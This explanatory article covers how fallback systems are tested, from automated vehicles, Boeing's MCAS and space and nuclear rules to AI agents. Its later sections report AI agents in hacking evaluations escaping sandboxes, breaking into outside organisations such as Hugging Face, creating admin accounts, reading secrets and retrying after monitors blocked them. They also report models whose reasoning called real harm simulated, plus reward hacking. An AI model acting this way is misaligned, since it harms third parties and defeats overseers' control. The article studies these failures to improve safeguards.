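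These safeguards depend on regulators having the time and skill to challenge weak arguments. Nieh acknowledged that the value of the NRC's reforms will depend on how well the agency carries them out. The FAA has an even larger task. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* reports 217 US commercial launches in 2025, while the US Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. The proposals it describes would give operators more flexibility in how they demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, so FAA staff may have to judge more unusual arguments as flights increase. The agency is hiring more staff, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*.

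A regulator can also make proof less burdensome by requiring the fallback less often. In November 2026 the FAA proposed conditions under which operators could switch off a rocket's flight-abort capability during parts of a mission and reactivate it later. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley, says the proposal would also clarify when an operator doesn't have to abort a flight. Showing that it is safe to switch off the destruct system requires an analysis of where a failing rocket could come down and who might be there, because tests of the system can't show this.

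## Fallbacks in automated vehicles and aircraft

Engineers can calculate how a pipe or a turbine will respond to a fault, but they have no comparable way to predict everything a neural network will do on the road. Designers of automated vehicles therefore often add a simpler fallback and try to show that it will always take over in time, instead of trying to prove that the network itself is safe.

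### The Simplex architecture

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a company's paper about its own automation software, traces this design, called the Simplex architecture or runtime assurance, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The design has four parts. An advanced controller normally drives the vehicle, but the design treats it as untrusted. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the vehicle to safety from its current state. A switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback and when it may return. The fallback is a controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

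The F-16 fighter has a fallback of this kind, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to hit the ground, perhaps after losing consciousness, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

This approach appeals to developers mainly because they can retrain the network without redoing the proof, provided the monitor, switching rule, fallback and vehicle stay the same. The monitor must also be independent of the network. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model's confidence in its own output can't replace the monitor, because in unfamiliar conditions that confidence may be high even when the output is wrong.

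### Why the switch must happen early

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) whose fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and τ the delay before braking starts, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

With no delay it stops in 20² ÷ 10, or 40 metres. Each second of delay adds 20 metres.

If an obstacle is 60 metres away, the car stops just in time when braking is delayed by one second. If the delay is two seconds, the car has only 20 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). The brakes perform identically in both cases, so testing them alone would not reveal the problem.

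The monitor must also allow for what the untrusted controller might do during the delay. If the controller accelerates the car at 2 metres per second squared for that one second, the car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second, then needs another 48 metres to stop. The total is 69 metres, so a monitor designed for a steady speed would switch about nine metres too late.

The delay before a fallback takes effect includes the time needed to measure the danger, decide to act and start the fallback. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured part of this delay for a vehicle that can hand its planning to a remote computer. Switching back to the onboard planner took an average of 96 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels about 1.9 metres. The switch was significantly faster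 when the onboard planner was already running at a low rate. The measurement covers only the software switch, not the time the brakes take to respond.

Switching to a fallback too early also causes problems. A car that brakes for harmless shadows is annoying and may be hit from behind. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a robot collides and how often it uses its fallback, because a robot that avoids collisions only by constantly stopping is not useful.

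### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof for such a design usually shows that if the vehicle starts in a safe state and certain assumptions hold, the monitor and fallback will keep it safe. The proof covers more cases than any set of tests because it applies to every combination of speed and distance in the model.

In the braking example, the proof assumes that the road provides enough grip, the sensors measure distance accurately, and braking starts within the stated delay. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop even without a delay. If a sensor reads 63 metres when the true distance is 60, the monitor may switch three metres too late. Designers can add a margin for errors of a known size, but this doesn't help if the sensors miss an obstacle.

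*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing a contract for each component that states its assumptions, including sensor quality and limits on delay. When an assumption fails, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded. The paper also warns that strong benchmark results for a model don't establish that the complete system will fail safely.

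In *Calibrated Predictive Safety*, a robot that finds no acceptable action tries four fallbacks in order: braking to a stop, reversing to an earlier safe position, searching for a new plan, and asking a human to take control remotely. The paper describes the braking manoeuvre as verified offline for every state in the robot's operating range and always available, under a stated assumption. If that assumption is false, the robot may lose its first fallback.

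A proof of the switching logic also doesn't cover the hardware running it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an additional engineering decision to put that logic in a separate fault domain, where one fault can't disable both controllers. Without this separation, a single power failure could disable both the network and its fallback (a common-cause failure). The paper also recommends a separate protection path that can cut off the robot's movement, and a specified limit on how long the fallback can hold position.

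Physical tests are therefore still useful when a proof exists, because they can check its assumptions. For example, engineers can measure braking on wet roads or the monitor's delay when the computer is busy.

### Where the vehicle should stop

The last of a fallback's five steps is to hold the safe condition. For an automated vehicle, this is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't continue its trip. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

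*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes fallbacks by how much of the vehicle's function they preserve. A fail-safe design stops the vehicle. A fail-degraded design lets it keep driving with restrictions, for instance to reach the shoulder, while a fail-operational design has enough redundancy to continue at full performance. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it lands.

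The manoeuvre that brings a car to a safe stop can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, but the software had misclassified the collision.

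### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated vehicles. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track testing and real-world trials that their design is robust and complies with traffic rules. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the manufacturer's safety management is subject to audit and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

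The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, says authorities would assess the evidence and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

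The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance, the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or exactly where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space.

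Flexibility about where to stop makes sense because the safest place depends on the road and the fault, but it makes two manufacturers' fallbacks harder to compare with a standard test. Manufacturers have to report cases in which a vehicle needed to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) and failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occurred on the way there. Under that wording, a car that stopped in a fast lane could count as a success, and a manoeuvre like the Cruise taxi's might not need a report under this heading.

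The rules' legal status is complicated because the forum approved them under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, says that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. Parties to that agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

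The version under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. The version under the 1998 agreement doesn't apply automatically in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the regulation, and can give written notice if it decides it can't.

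### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained in a blog post three days later that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. California's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles, which both regulate driverless taxis, said they were looking into the incident, but their statements do not independently confirm the cause. Waymo's explanation is plausible and unflattering,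 but the company did not say in its post how many requests were waiting or how long the vehicles stood still.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. If 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day vehicles send 20 requests a minute and rarely wait. If a power cut raises this to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 120 every minute. After five minutes 600 vehicles are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait another seven and a half minutes. Each of these vehicles would have passed a test in which it approached an unlit traffic light alone and received an answer within a minute.

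The vehicles' demands were not independent, because a single power cut darkened hundreds of signals. Amazon's 2001 outage followed the same pattern.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It planned to give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but the vehicles would then make more decisions without human confirmation. To check the change, the company could simulate the whole fleet during a power cut and hold drills in which real remote workers receive many requests at once. The drills should include poor mobile connections, since a long power cut can also disable phone masts.

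### Drivers as the fallback

In some automated cars the fallback is the person in the driver's seat, who may look away from the road but must take over when asked. Drivers take much longer to do this than a computer. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 54 metres in that time. Braking to a stop brings the total to about 94 metres.

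Average takeover times hide large differences between drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would have travelled between 38 and 514 metres. The same people were generally slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a magazine.

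The longest takeover times are a poor estimate for emergencies, because people hurry when they sense danger. But the short times may be optimistic, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, unlike a commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for months. A driver can also grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. A design that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little time, so the car has to keep driving safely for longer than that and stop by itself if nobody responds.

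This is one reason such cars need backup equipment even though a person is available. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT has redundant braking and steering so the car remains controllable if a component fails.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. If MCAS activated by mistake, the fallback was the crew, who had to recognise the problem and counter it.

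In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. If the crew took a little over nine seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a 2019 report on these assumptions that Boeing had tested the crew's response in a simulator by reproducing the stabilizer's movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. Two crashes followed this testing, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the crews had to work out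 what was wrong amid all of these.

Boeing had earlier evidence that four seconds might be too short. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. But another crew did manage the failure on the same aircraft the day before the Indonesian accident. They stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew was therefore a fallback with a considerable probability of failure on demand, but the assessment was based on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly.

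Boeing's simulator test resembles the unit test on Genesis, which checked the circuit without the deceleration that was supposed to close it. A more representative test would have started with a false sensor reading and let every resulting alarm sound. Boeing could have run it in a simulator, without risking an aircraft, as long as the pilots did not know which fault to expect.

### Separate and integrated tests

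Several 2026 papers bear on whether engineers can test a monitor and its fallback separately. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested four fallbacks with each of three monitors, keeping the monitor's settings the same while changing the fallback.

Retreating gave the best balance between task completion and safety. Holding still lowered the robot's task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points without measurably reducing hazards. The other two fallbacks altered the robot's movements as little as possible. One raised the hazard rate by 9 to 14 points and the other by 15 to 33 points, and neither significantly improved task success. Testing the monitor alone could not have revealed these differences. The researchers could attribute them to the fallback only because they ran controlled experiments,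 changing one part at a time, rather than a single demonstration of the whole system.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) show that a fallback can work as designed but not handle the faults that occur. They used fault injection to give a simulated car bad high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex fallback responded to collision risks but detected none of these faults, because its monitor did not check for them. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no fallback.

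A second monitor checked whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate was still 44% because, as in the braking example, the fallback often acted too late for the car to recover. Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out, and raised the success rate to 73%. Part of this improvement may be because they designed both the faults and the monitor. They also measured completed missions, not accidents, so the study is better evidence that monitors can have blind spots than that their monitor would prevent accidents.

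Two of the reviews find similar gaps where parts connect. *Contingency Planning* warns that the logic for handing control between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists in testing, formal verification and runtime monitoring often work separately and make inconsistent assumptions. The article is a research agenda based on workshop discussions, not an experiment. In the braking example, suppose one team proves that the car will stop in time if braking starts within 0.5 seconds, while another approves a monitor and switch that take 0.8 seconds. Each team's work may be correct on its own terms, but at 20 metres per second the car needs 6 metres more to stop than the proof allows.

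## Fallbacks around AI models and agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a model that only answers questions, it can work for hours without anyone approving each step. Its fallbacks resemble the monitor-and-switch designs used in vehicles, but the monitor is often another language model, and the safe action is usually to stop the agent or restrict what it can do. The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

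### Five kinds of fallback

The most drastic fallback is to stop everything an agent is doing on a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier model that monitors agents for attempts to leave a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A milder fallback withdraws a tool or network access and lets the agent continue. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions and denies dangerous ones. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do. Handing work to a person in this way is a third kind of fallback. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

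A service can also route a request to another model when the first one fails or a safeguard blocks it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by a company founder, lists the equivalent for robots, a backup controller, alongside a safe stop and handing over to a person. Routing keeps the service running, but it helps only if the second model doesn't share the first one's fault.

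Finally, developers can restore an earlier version of a model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It restarted from a saved copy that had not learned this behaviour, and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning it again. Restoring a model can't undo what it has already done to other people's systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes permission limits and human approval alongside rollback in its basic design for an agent.

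### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026 both companies disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The companies had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated test environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents away from the internet.

OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could get software through a shared internal service. From 8 July, they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems followed on 19 July, and OpenAI's staff connected that activity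 to the intrusion the next day.

Anthropic had wrongly assumed that its hacking tests were cut off from the internet. The tests ran in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed.

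The flaw in the software service and the open connection were failures of prevention. They created demands, and the fallbacks then had to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January, Anthropic | The agent's own command to abandon the task | The command did not work |
| From April, Anthropic | None acting during the runs | One agent stopped by itself; the others kept attacking |
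| 27 June, OpenAI | Alert to on-call staff | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July, OpenAI | Taking the shared service offline | It worked, but agents reached the internet again after the service returned |
| 19 July, OpenAI | Stopping the tests | Staff began about five and a half hours after the alert |

The January incident is the clearest example of a failed fallback. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It recognised this and issued an abort command, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's computer, and the session ended only when it had used up its allowance of text. Even one test of the abort command beforehand would have revealed the misconfiguration.

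### How OpenAI stopped its agents

Of the five steps in a fallback, OpenAI detected the problem early but failed at the next step. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent gain internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, but the incident managers did not realise how much the agents had been communicating with one another. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight,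 some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline doesn't record any use of those credentials. If the agents had used them to switch off the monitoring, they would have disabled part of the fallback meant to stop them.

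Ending the agents' programs was only part of the safe action, because an agent can leave behind accounts and credentials for others to use. That same day, agents in a separate test had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

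Maintaining the safe condition was also difficult. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version running and stopped it. Many workloads involving Astra, a newer family of models, also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 19 July, meeting both limits would have meant a pause by about 13:03, before the next event in the company's timeline at 14:43. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It has not reported how quickly its staff stop a run in practice.

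Most of this account comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the crash of the shared service and the response on 19 July, which are most relevant to the fallback.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic ran its monitors on recordings of the agents' actions to test whether the monitors would have caught its incidents. The agents were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. This is a form of fault injection, and it is safe because the recorded actions aren't carried out again. The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, so it could have alerted staff but not blocked an action.

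| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm | About 50% |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Nothing flagged | Not given |

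The classifiers in the first row flag hacking in general, so Anthropic can't use them in tests that ask a model to hack, even though that row looks the most reassuring. Auto mode mostly missed the research model's attack, possibly because the attack looked like a normal exercise and Anthropic had told auto mode to allow those.

The results show that a model's written reasoning can help or mislead the offline monitor. Mythos 5 had published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor judged the attack harmless because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the research model, however, the reasoning revealed the harm. Removing the reasoning would therefore help the monitor catch the first incident but make it miss the harm from the research model. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and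 acting if either version raised a flag, would have caught all three incidents, though it would probably also raise more false alarms.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking classifier catches these behaviours reliably, but gives no figures. OpenAI similarly claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. Both claims are plausible, but the engineers already knew what had happened when they built or expanded these monitors, just as the LOFT calculation was made after the test.

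Replays mainly test detection and decision, because a recording can't react to being blocked. Anthropic also let the models continue from the point where auto mode would have stopped them. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic ran too few of these trials to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually get past auto mode.

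### What differs from engineered systems

The five steps and the need to look for hidden faults apply to AI fallbacks as they do to a standby generator. But AI fallbacks are much easier to test repeatedly, because researchers can restart an agent from any point in a recorded run, whereas they can't return a capsule to the instant before an abort. Anthropic did this with its research model, which had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. The company initially took this as an encouraging sign, but a single success in a real emergency had made the safeguard look far more reliable than it was. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

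Triggers are also less predictable. A pressure switch trips at a known pressure, whereas a learned classifier may respond differently to two descriptions of the same event. It can raise too many false alarms as well. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 99 dangerous runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real.

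Staff who learn that most alerts are false may start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about some flawed training tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. There can also be far more material than people can read. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, a first filter reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. A Claude model reviewed these and found only the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

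AI systems also change more often than most engineered systems. Testing auto mode on Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how auto mode would handle the research model, since it blocked 66% of one model's actions and 7% of the other's. Each new model is therefore a reason to retest the fallback, just as a disconnected plug is a reason to retest a rocket's destruct system. Configurations can change too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and OpenAI plans to have its models regularly attack its research systems to check that the protections still work.

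A model and its monitor may share weaknesses. The offline monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning was itself based on a Claude model, Opus 4.8. The two could have learned similar habits from similar training, in which case their failures would have a common cause. But another developer's model might also have accepted the same reasoning. Testing monitors from several developers on the same recording would help distinguish these explanations. A rule that cuts off any run that contacts an outside address doesn't depend on reasoning, so it is likely to fail in different ways.

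### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model may look for signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The usual concern is that a model will behave well when it recognises a test and worse in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

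In a related but reverse problem, Mythos 5 did real harm while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first suggested that the model had believed this, partly because its instructions said it had no internet access. After further experiments, the company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

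The same method revealed a different weakness in Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers reran the original scene, the model interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the factors that most affected this model's behaviour.

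Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by breaking its rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. These rates may therefore overstate the danger in real use, but they could also understate it if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

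Evaluation awareness affects some parts of a fallback more than others. The result depends on whether the agent thinks it is in a test when the fallback consists of asking the agent to stop or wait for approval, but not when the operator's computers cut off its access directly. Detection is also vulnerable, because a monitor has nothing to detect if the agent behaves well during tests. Replaying recorded attacks avoids this problem, but only for attacks that have already happened or that researchers can invent.

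Outside checks of these conclusions are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the relevant part of the company's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from an internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. A separate agreement, which Anthropic had signed by 9 September 2026, gives METR much wider access to investigate the four incidents.

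### Simulated tests and tests in the real configuration

Supporters of simulated environments say they allow more test runs and make them safer. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review were part of the incidents it disclosed, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. This estimate is rough because the runs involved different models and four of the six involved attacks on the same company, but a handful of demonstrations clearly isn't enough. In a simulation, an agent can also publish a malicious package without infecting anyone.

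Anthropic's simulated version of the Hugging Face attack shows how to check that a simulation can detect misbehaviour. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The simulation could therefore reveal the behaviour in at least one model prone to it. Without that check, the ordinary models' result could have meant that the simulation was too unrealistic to elicit the attack from any model.

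The main objection is that designers simulate only what they have thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. A simulated environment may also differ from the real one in its permissions, software and staff. An abort command could work in the simulation but be broken in the real environment.

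Testing in the configuration that people use would have exposed that fault. It could also show whether staff can find every running copy of a model, how they handle many alerts at once, and how long they take to act in the middle of the night. The configuration can also greatly affect the model's behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its Codex product could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside the permitted scope by more than a factor of 100. That result is weak evidence about the research setup in which the incident happened, so developers need to test the fallbacks in both the product and the research setup.

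These tests are risky because the agent has real permissions. If it escapes during a drill, it may reach other people's systems before anyone stops it, and even a successful drill interrupts work. Developers can avoid much of this danger by replacing the agent with a simple program that performs one harmless but forbidden action, such as contacting an outside computer that the company owns. The real monitor, staff and shutdown tools would still have to respond, and developers could time them.

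When its first route was blocked, Mythos 5 tried another, which a scripted program wouldn't do. To test whether a sandbox can withstand this behavior, Anthropic recommends having the model itself try to escape before an evaluation begins. People should supervise the attempt closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This tests the real sandbox, and the second should contain the model if the first fails.

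## Applying these standards to AI fallbacks

AI companies largely decide for themselves whether to run drills like these. The main AI laws and standards often mention stopping a system or switching to a backup, but none explicitly requires a company to invoke the fallback and show that it works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or dispatch ambulances. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to test such a system before it goes on sale or into use, against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

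Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. It does not cover what happens after the system stops. For example, an ambulance service that safely halts its dispatch software still has to send ambulances without it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because of the word "may", a provider could comply without any backup. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur.

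A lawyer could still argue that the Act requires some kind of test. Testing under Article 9 must ensure that a system meets the other requirements for high-risk systems, including that someone can stop it. On that reading, a provider must at least check the stop button. But pressing it once in a laboratory might be enough, because the Act sets no success rate, number of trials or degree of realism for the check.

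None of the three articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

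The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, cites delays in preparing technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still working on them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the Act. A standard could supply the missing detail about testing fallbacks. If it only repeated the Act's general wording, a company could be presumed to comply without ever invoking its fallback.

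According to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendments took machinery, such as factory robots, out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write the same requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

The amendments also clarify when AI counts as a safety component of a product, which affects whether the high-risk rules apply. The test is whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI monitor that stops a machine when someone comes too close would qualify, while one that only makes the machine more efficient would not.

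### Standards and laws elsewhere

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and make clear who is responsible for using those mechanisms. It also recommends that they regularly evaluate systems for safety and demonstrate that the systems can fail safely. This is closer to a call for proof than anything in the EU Act, but the framework is voluntary and each organisation chooses its own method.

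ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, is more closely related to the standards for shutdown valves. Among other arrangements, it covers a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, much like the Simplex design in vehicles. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC TS 22440, includes a part on requirements, where a rule on proof tests would fit naturally.

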